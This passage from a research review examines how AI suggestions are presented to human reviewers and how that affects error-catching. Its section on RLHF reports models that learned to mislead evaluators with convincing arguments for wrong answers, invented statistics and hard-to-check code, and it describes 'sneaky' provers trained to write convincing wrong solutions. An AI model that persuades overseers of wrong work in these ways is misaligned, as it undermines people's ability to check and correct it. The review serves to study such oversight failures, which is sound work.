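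The base 7 task contained a fault that neither kind of highlight marked. Deleting the extra "0" was enough to pass every test, but the program would still fail in one unusual case. Three of the nine people with predicted-edit highlights submitted code with that fault, as did three of ten with low-probability highlights and two of eleven without highlights. The rates are too similar, and the groups too small, to show an effect. Among those who submitted the fault, people with predicted-edit highlights did so soonest, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 without highlights. This might mean some stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlighted character.

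QE4PE allows a more direct comparison, because its error detector missed some of the planted errors.

| Planted errors | Fixed without highlights | Fixed with error-detector highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted in both languages (6 errors) | 61% | 78% |
| Highlighted in one language (4) | 21% | 52% |
| Highlighted in neither language (3) | 39% | 36% |

Translators with the error detector fixed more of the errors it highlighted than translators without highlights did, and about as many of those it missed. The average for the missed errors combines opposite results, though. All six translators without highlights removed a piece of added text that the detector had missed, but only three of the six with the detector did. The translators with the detector did better on two wrong acronyms that it had also missed. One of these was in the same passage as another wrong acronym, which the detector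 had highlighted in Italian, so a highlight may sometimes lead people to errors nearby.

Highlighting more of the errors didn't lead translators to fix more of them. The uncertainty highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages, while the error detector's highlights covered only 62%, yet translators fixed 60% with either kind of highlight. The uncertainty highlights also covered 16% to 20% of the text, compared with 12% for the error detector's, so each one was a weaker reason to stop and check.

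Translators in QE4PE who noticed that the highlights had missed errors said they went back to checking every sentence, which protects quality but saves no time. The law students didn't neglect unhighlighted text either. In a parallel study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, participants spent the same proportion of their time on each section of a complaint with or without highlights. However, those highlights marked influential words rather than possible errors, so unhighlighted text didn't appear to have been checked.

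MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture that was meant to slow people down. Business researchers there wrote two executive summaries with the help of ChatGPT drafts. One group received plain drafts. Another received drafts with orange highlights on statements that might be false and a blue list of points from the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group received the same additions plus purple highlights on text that matched the prompt or known sources. The experimenters used algorithms and people to choose the highlights.

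People with plain drafts missed 31% more errors than people with highlighted drafts in the first task and 10% more in the second. Marking only possible errors and omissions did not significantly increase the time people took. Adding the purple highlights made people 43% slower than the plain group in the first task and 61% slower in the second. The experimenters also planted errors that were not highlighted, but the article doesn't report separately how many of those errors people caught.

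The largest improvement was for omissions, which an ordinary highlight can't mark because there are no words to colour. In QE4PE, one planted error removed a negation, so the sentence reported significant differences where the original reported none. Three of six translators fixed it without highlights, compared with two of six when the passage had uncertainty highlights in both languages. At Accenture, people with plain drafts caught 17% of omissions, while those with a list of missing points caught 54%, or 48% if they also had the purple highlights.

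## Wording, length and polish

Two texts can make the same claim on the same evidence but differ in grammar, length and tone. A language model can turn "maybe 20% fewer tickets?? check w/ Sam" into "We anticipate a 20% reduction in support tickets" with no information about the tickets. The new sentence looks more reliable but rests on the same guess, and it omits the author's doubt and the reminder to check with Sam.

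Readers may take good writing as a sign of good work. People tend to judge statements as truer when they are easy to take in, a quality psychologists call "processing fluency". Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, argue that this used to be a sensible habit, because polished prose took education and editing. Once AI polishes every report, including careless ones, readers can't judge the work by how well it is written. Similarly, a convincing explanation isn't evidence that a suggestion is right if every suggestion comes with one. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a similar argument about scientific papers, though without data.

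AI text also tends to read well. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and found the human one easier to read only about 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues asked 81 people to rate fluent summaries, some accurate and some fabricated. Without any further signal, the fabrications averaged 6.28 and the accurate summaries 5.78, which was not a significant difference. This shows that people couldn't tell them apart by reading, but not that fluency misled them, since both kinds were fluent. Testing the effect of fluency would require comparing rough and polished versions of the same text.

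### A rough draft and a polished one

The software company Atlassian ran such an experiment and published the results on its website. It asked 903 office workers to evaluate a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to the IT department. The proposal had two basic flaws. It described a self-help site but no way of getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of the number of requests. Participants saw a rough version, a version polished by AI, or the polished version labelled as an early draft.

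| Outcome | Polished version compared with rough version |
|---|---|
| Noticed that there was no plan to get people to use the site | 22% less likely |
| Noticed the wrong measure of success | 15% less likely |
| Willingness to give feedback | 18% lower |
| Time spent reviewing | 62% longer |
| Thought the author had put in a lot of effort | 1.7 times as likely |
| Thought the draft was close to final | 2.5 times as likely |

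Atlassian gives only relative changes in detection, so a 22% drop could mean that the share of reviewers who noticed the flaw fell from 90% to 70% or from 20% to 16%, which would have very different practical effects.

Processing fluency does not explain the result well, because reviewers read the polished version 31% more slowly. They also spent 62% more time on it, which implies that the text was between 12% and 24% longer, depending on how Atlassian calculated reading speed. The AI had added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. Reviewers may have missed the flaws because there was more to read, or because they thought the author had finished and didn't want criticism.

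The results with an early-draft label support the idea that reviewers criticised the polished draft less because they thought it was finished. With the label, the share of reviewers who considered the polished draft close to final fell from 37% to 21%, and willingness to criticise returned to the level for the rough version. Atlassian says the label almost entirely removed the effect of polish, but it doesn't give separate figures for the flaws that reviewers caught. The labelled version also came with an explicit request for feedback, which could have made the difference on its own.

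Every version of the proposal in the experiment had flaws, so the results can't show whether polish made people worse at judging the proposal or just less inclined to object. The drop in willingness to give feedback suggests that at least some of the effect was reluctance. People may also have held back out of politeness to a colleague, and might be blunter about a machine's suggestion. According to Atlassian, polish greatly reduced detection among people under 30 and entry-level staff, but made little difference to managers and people over 45.

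Independent evidence for the effect is indirect. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors revising research abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones. The difference came mainly from properties of the text such as readability, and less experienced authors seemed to mistake fluency for quality. This fits Atlassian's finding about junior staff. But authors may also change a text less because it needs less revision, and comparing edits doesn't measure whether anyone missed an error.

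### Saying "I'm not sure"

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" gives the reader a reason to be careful if the model uses it more often when it is wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hedges that were no more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Their 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most with help from a fictional search engine whose answers were right half the time. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023.

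One group saw the answers without hedges. Two others saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one group in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and the other in impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
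| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

Compared with no hedges, first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. The two groups with hedges did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the evidence favoring first-person hedges over impersonal ones is weaker than it may appear. The two groups did differ in how willing people were to use the system.

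An exploratory analysis separates the answers that had hedges from those that didn't.

| Participants' accuracy | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

In the first-person group, discrimination (*d′*) was about the same without a hedge (1.26) as with one (1.29), while the response criterion (*c*) rose from −0.79 to −0.59. The hedges made people less willing to accept an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the hedges were placed at random, they could not be expected to improve discrimination. At these rates, adding a first-person hedge improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time, and adding an impersonal hedge only if it is wrong more than about 43% of the time.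 A much more reliable system would therefore lower its users' accuracy if it hedged every answer.

Hedges also didn't undo the harm from wrong answers. On questions the AI got wrong, people without the AI were right 64.7% of the time, well above the rate for the groups that saw hedges.

The wording seems to have affected how people explained the system's uncertainty. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited its own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Readers who blame the system have more reason to check other sources. However, participants didn't find the system more human-like when it used "I", so there is no sign that the effect came from the system seeming like a person. Kim and colleagues warn that the first person might also strengthen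 unjustified claims of certainty.

Small changes in a phrase can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on answers with different openings.

| Opening | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of phrases with similar scores is unreliable. But the difference between the top and bottom of the list is far too large to be due to chance. In the medical experiment, however, people still agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. There the hedge came at the start of a full paragraph with reasons and links, which may have influenced readers more than the hedge did.

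Hedges at least push people towards caution, unlike the red shading on uncertain words in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied hedging and length together. Across their main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that a language model's answer was right. In the part that varied the wording, an answer could express low, medium or high confidence and come with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34.

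People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The long explanations added information that these readers could not use. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, and someone able to check the reasons might benefit more.

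The same experiment shows how hard it is to change tone without changing content. One question was about a moving cart that hits another cart and sticks to it. The model correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it invented a bad reason for doubt, adding that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

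Hedges worked better when they matched the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the responses where the wording happened to match, with "not sure" for low confidence, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

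Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though. Participants in these experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions. In the accuracy formula, *r* was very low because people who suspected an error usually didn't know the right answer. Better hedging would be more useful to a reviewer who could look the answer up or pass the case to an expert.

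### Text that is easy to read and text that is easy to check

An answer can be pleasant to read and still give the reader nothing to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, include a problem about two flatmates, Tom and Jerry, who want to paint rooms of 600, 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, and they will split the cost. An invented answer that is easy to read might be:

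> Tom and Jerry will need four gallons of paint, so each of them should set aside $100.

The solution in the paper, which a model wrote with the aim of being wrong but convincing, is long and repetitive. Its main steps are:

> 600 + 300 + 250 = 1150 square feet. 1150 / 400 = 3.25, so they need 4 gallons. 4 × $50 = $200, and half of that is $100.

Both answers are wrong, but only the solution that includes its working shows where the mistake is. Dividing 1150 by 400 gives 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each person pays $75. A reader of the short answer would have to solve the whole problem to find the mistake. Cutting the "tedious" arithmetic from the long solution would make it quicker to read but harder to check.

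Good organisation can help reviewers find errors in computer code. If a program is divided into small named functions, a reviewer can test each part separately. With one long block of nested loops, they may have to run the whole program and hope that their tests expose the fault.

### Training on human approval

Developers can also change how a model writes by changing what they reward during training, which can affect reviewers even if the interface stays the same. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. If raters tend to favor confident, well-argued answers, the model can raise its score by arguing better without being right more often.

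Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In one task, a model answered a question about a passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge the answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

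| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. These rates cover only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. With the reward in the top row, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes either way and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

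Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as starting in favour of one option and ending in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about scientific publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated loops, so the students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

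Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the original training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the middle row of the table with the full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

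They also found that the programming set-up had cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two kinds of training, and they accept that training on approval can in principle teach a model to mislead. The original human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound convincing, but it is unclear how often normal training produces such a model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that RLHF can encourage empty rhetoric, evasive wording and unverified claims, which would make the model's hedges less informative.

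### Training for checkable writing

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model whose solutions would be easy to check. They first showed that rewarding a model only for right answers doesn't achieve this. A model trained that way on school mathematics became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People checking them under a time limit became slower and less accurate.

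The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main version, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so.

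The verifier trained on the sneaky solutions in later rounds. As the verifier got harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that a weaker reader could follow. The researchers hoped people could follow them too.

To find out, they gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected almost 16,000 judgements. As training progressed, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as they had been before training, and it solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might avoid the tax by letting one model solve the problem in its own way and training another to turn the solution into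 a proof people can check.

The experiment used only easy mathematics with known answers, and the training needs those answers to reward the right solutions. In a smaller pilot test, ten contractors judged wrong solutions from the sneaky prover, and their accuracy fell as its training progressed. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. But the solutions also changed, from having several obvious mistakes in the early rounds to having a single subtle flaw in otherwise sound working.

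## Who answers first, and how much work a correction takes

The same AI suggestion can be presented to a reviewer in different ways. Suppose an insurer uses AI to sort damaged cars into "repair" and "write off". The screen might show the AI's answer immediately, or only after the claims handler has entered their own. The AI's answer might already be selected, so a handler who clicks "next" accepts it, or the box might start empty. A handler who disagrees might be able to change the answer with one click, or might have to type a reason and wait for a manager's approval.

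These choices determine whether the reviewer or the AI answers first, which answer is the default, and how much work it takes to overrule the AI. They can change the final answer even though, unlike an explanation or a list of sources, they add no evidence about the car.

### When overruling is worth the effort

A simple cost comparison shows why effort might matter. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate, after looking at the case, of the chance that the suggestion is wrong. Overruling a wrong suggestion brings a benefit *B*, overruling a right one does harm *L*, and overruling takes effort *k* either way. It is worthwhile on average when

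*p*·*B* − (1 − *p*)·*L* > *k*

which is the same as

*p* > (*k* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose the benefit and the harm are both worth 10 points to the claims handler.

| Effort of overruling | How sure the handler must be that the suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 points (one click) | More than 50% |
| 4 points (typing a reason) | More than 70% |
| 8 points (typing a reason and getting approval) | More than 90% |
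| 10 points or more | Never worth overruling |

Suppose the handler thinks each of ten suggestions is 60% likely to be wrong, and six of them are. If overruling a suggestion takes one click, the handler overrules all ten, which catches six errors but changes four right answers to wrong ones. If overruling requires typing a reason, the handler accepts all ten and misses the six errors. Extra effort should therefore lead to more missed errors, fewer needless corrections and lower overall accuracy.

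Effort matters much less when the reviewer has a lot at stake. If catching an error were worth 100 points instead of 10, having to type a reason would raise the threshold only from about 9% to 13%. But *B* is the benefit as the reviewer feels it, and someone paid a fixed fee to check a stranger's data may feel very little of the harm an error does later.

### Typing in the right number

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of correction effort in an experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each below a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel). The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves and included errors of the kinds that language models make.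 Half of the participants only had to flag a wrong value, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

People who had to enter a corrected value flagged fewer suggestions. They missed more errors, as expected when corrections take more work, but they also flagged fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though accuracy did not differ between the groups in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

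The scores come from the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Accuracy rose by two points even though people missed more errors, so the share of right suggestions that they flagged must have fallen by about five points or more. The extra work therefore discouraged more needless flags than useful ones.

That doesn't fit the claims handler's example, where the abandoned corrections were right six times out of ten. Perhaps people with mild doubts overestimated the chance of an error, or perhaps looking for a replacement made them check again. Someone who suspects that 533 is wrong may discover, while looking for the correct number, that 533 is the only number in the table that fits. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also measured accuracy only by whether people flagged the right suggestions, so it doesn't show how often they typed the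 right replacement.

Beck and colleagues suggest that organisations split the work if they want people to flag more errors. One group would judge the suggestions and another would correct the flagged ones, so that flagging never creates extra work for the person doing it. The first group should then catch some of the errors that are now missed, but based on these results it would also raise more needless flags for the second group to handle.

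Whether participants caught an error seems to have depended far more on what they knew than on how much typing a correction took. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the counting rules, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. For one table, the suggestion was right, but seeing why required understanding two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The study had no comparison group that worked without suggestions.

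### Payment, first impressions and attitudes

The researchers also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 fee, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy, missed errors or needless flags. The reward for each extra right answer may have been too small. If one more right answer raised a person's chance of the bonus by five percentage points, it would be worth less than four pence, or roughly what the task paid for ten seconds of work. People may also have been trying their best already, and more money would not have helped someone who didn't understand the accounting rules.

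Early experience of the AI made no meaningful difference either. Half of the participants saw three correct suggestions first and the other half saw three wrong ones, but both groups treated the next seven in much the same way. Many experiments, including the mammography study, begin with a run of correct suggestions to build trust. Three may be too few to do this, or people may have judged each table on its own merits.

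Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics flagged more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so part of their advantage came from being readier to object, which helps when four in seven suggestions are wrong. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

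### Judging before seeing the advice

People often start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer should prevent this. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 150 people in Spain.

Participants read about three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group gave their own verdict (high, medium or low) and then saw the AI's rating, which they could confirm or modify. The other group did the same two steps in reverse order.

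| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Own verdict first | AI's verdict first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own verdict | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Right after confirming or modifying the AI's verdict | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Ended that step with the AI's wrong verdict | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Ended that step with "medium" | 43.2% | 46.1% |

(The percentages for "medium" follow from the other published counts.)

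People who judged before seeing the AI's wrong advice gave much better verdicts at first, but most of their advantage disappeared once they saw it. Of these 74 people, 49 were right before they saw the advice and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a right answer. That left 43.2% of them right, against 34.2% of the people who did not judge first, and the difference was not significant.

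Few of them adopted the AI's verdict outright, and many more settled on "medium". Effort can't explain this, because confirming the AI's verdict took one click, while choosing "medium" meant pressing "modify" and then selecting an answer. These people seem to have treated the AI's verdict as a second opinion and chosen an answer between it and their own. Counting only agreement with the AI would have missed most of its harmful effect on their answers.

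The layout may have contributed too. In the EduPanel experiment, raters' own scores stood unless they changed them after seeing the AI's score. Here, people who had already given the right verdict had to press "modify" and enter it again. A fairer test of having people judge first would keep their own answer unless they changed it.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, and removed the more ambiguous statements. Participants now gave their own verdicts as a probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first gave an average of 18, against 28 for people who had already seen the advice. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But after confirming or modifying the AI's verdicts, the two groups did about equally well, with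 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the others right in all three cases with wrong advice.

The researchers therefore propose that people make the decision and the AI offer a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. The person's first answer stays on record, so wrong advice can't replace it unnoticed. But this loses most of the time the AI could save, since someone has to do the whole task unaided and someone else has to resolve the disagreements. Answering first may also make people stick to their own mistakes, as they often did in the data Berger and colleagues pooled.

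### Answers that are already filled in

Agudo and colleagues modelled their screens on RisCanvi, a system that prison officials in Catalonia use to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The official sees the system's rating and either confirms or modifies it. Modifying it takes more work, because a second person must validate the change. Officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, according to an investigation the researchers cite, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

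We would expect these numbers if the default were powerful, but they don't prove that it is. The 3.2% covers all ratings, including correct ones. An official may also agree that an inmate belongs in the high-risk group while knowing that most people in it will not reoffend. Isolating the effect of the default would require a comparison group of officials who had to enter a rating themselves.

Designers can also choose a different default for each part of a suggestion. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026), 11 teaching assistants at the University of Michigan used FeedbackWriter to comment on economics essays. For each requirement in the marking guide, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the student had met the requirement and drafted a comment. To discourage over-reliance, the designers left the final comment box empty, and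 teaching assistants had to click to insert the AI's draft. But the "requirement met" tick box was pre-filled with the AI's judgement, which they could reverse with one click. In interviews before the trial, four of five teaching assistants had said they wanted to make their own judgement before reading the AI's.

The assistants' final judgements matched the AI's 88.7% of the time. In a separate check, an expert marked 60 of the essays and agreed with the same AI method on 84.6% of 2,100 judgements. If the two samples are comparable and the expert was right, the AI got about 15 in every 100 judgements wrong and the assistants changed about 11, so at least four mistakes per 100 judgements remained. The estimate is rough because it depends on one expert's marking and the assistants often disagreed among themselves.

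Correcting the AI takes one click on the tick box whether it was too strict or too lenient, but deciding to correct it may take more work in one case than the other. If the AI is too strict and marks a requirement as missing, the assistant only has to find one sentence in the essay that meets the requirement. If it is too lenient, it highlights a sentence that looks relevant, and the assistant has to notice what the sentence lacks. One student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes" where the guide required "substitutes in consumption". By this reasoning, a lenient AI should be harder to correct than a strict one.

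The tool did not save the assistants any time, but they wrote more comments with it. Revised essays by students who got those comments met about 5% more of the requirements, by an AI-based score, than essays by students who got comments written without AI. Every assistant had the same defaults, so the trial can't show whether the empty comment box made the assistants more careful.

### Steps that make reviewers stop and think

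Judging first is one form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes reviewers think before they can accept a suggestion. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick decisions. Highlights can slow reviewers down in a similar way, as in the Accenture experiment. A code-review tool could hide an AI's patch until the reviewer has studied the problem.

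In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, participants had to find and replace the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate to a meal. According to Agudo and colleagues' summary of the results, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less than people who saw it first. No group avoided the AI's influence completely. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report that users also tended to find the steps that best reduced over-reliance frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

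Ghosh and colleagues compared two milder kinds of forcing in a study of 214 participants. They reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Participants rated whether the work was ready to use, completed the forcing step, then rated the work again and described any problems in writing.

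One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it, usually from a short list. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that just clicked "Proceed". The raw results therefore show that the assumptions exercise worked better than the what-if exercise, but they don't show that it worked better than no exercise. None of the exercises significantly changed how often people rejected sound work. People who did no exercise rejected it most often, so there is no sign that the exercises increased under-reliance.

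The paper also reports an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. It seems to contradict the raw results, and the paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy. In the adjusted analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback, compared with people who had no exercise (*p* = 0.002). But this analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and shows higher accuracy on the tasks with planted errors, where raw accuracy was lower. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had mistakenly counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, the assumptions exercise did improve accuracy compared with no exercise.

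The exercises did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. People rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination didn't produce significantly better judgements. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each version, six preferred the assumptions exercise, four preferred the what-if exercise and one preferred neither. Complaints were fairly mild. One person said the what-if question interrupted their thinking, and another called the assumptions exercise "more annoying than helpful".

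More demanding steps can take a lot of time without much benefit, as when Hurley and colleagues had people draw a robot's possible paths. A forcing step seems most likely to help when it directs people to where the error would be visible. In the interviews, both exercises led people back to parts of the plan and the source material they had skipped.

### Warnings and error rates

A warning takes less of the reviewer's time than any of these steps. It should raise *p*, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a suggestion is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings in three experiments with the same simulated medical task.

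Participants classified 60 images of tissue as healthy or diseased, depending on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A simulated AI labelled every image. It was always wrong about one type of image, which had a narrow 60–40 majority and made up a sixth of the total, and right about the rest. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

In the first experiment, some people learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased.

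| Experiment and message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same type of image with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

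(The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equal-sized groups.)

The paper concludes that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The averages fit this conclusion, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The clearest result is that people told the error rate made fewer mistakes than people given no figure, though this difference was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, similarly found that people accepted less advice when given either figure than when given none, with no difference between the two figures.

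The evidence for general warnings is mixed. A warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment, but the same warning made almost no difference to AI-assisted work in the third. People without AI made errors on only 4% of these images, so the wrong labels caused a great deal of over-reliance with or without a warning. More than 80% of the AI-assisted participants in the third experiment said they had noticed errors in the recommendations, but this evidently wasn't enough for them to identify which labels to reject.

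Vicente and Matute suggest that in the third experiment, the warning still protected people from copying the AI's mistake after the AI was switched off. In that phase, unwarned people, but not warned people, made significantly more errors than people who had never had AI. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so it is uncertain whether the warning protected people in this phase.

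In the first experiment, stating the AI's error rate did not appear to make people reject good advice. The groups made mistakes at similar rates on images that the AI labelled correctly. But the task was so easy that people could see the right answer on most of those images without help. A warning might do more harm where correct suggestions are harder to check.

General disclaimers in commercial products may have even less effect, since most people already know that AI can make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent thought that generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also marked the parts of sample notices that they liked or disliked. "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5 favourable marks for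 every unfavourable one, while "Verify the results" got 4.

The survey measured reactions to the wording, not whether either notice led anyone to catch an error. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked results at least some of the time. But 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would miss a believable mistake. Others decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step," one wrote. Several respondents asked for instructions on how to check quickly. Unlike another reminder that AI makes mistakes, such instructions would reduce the work of checking.

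## Reviewing code changes and the work of AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as clicking through websites, editing files and running code. The person who set the task often does something else in the meantime and comes back to a finished result. A mistake in any step can spoil that result. If each of 12 steps independently succeeds 98% of the time, all 12 succeed only 78% of the time.

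Agents keep a log of their steps, but most of it is no use to a reviewer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 logs of agents that had worked on websites. The average log had 12 steps, and only three mattered for checking the answer. The rest were steps such as loading pages, scrolling and running searches that were later abandoned. A summary is quicker to read, but it may leave out the step that went wrong.

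### One error from action to summary

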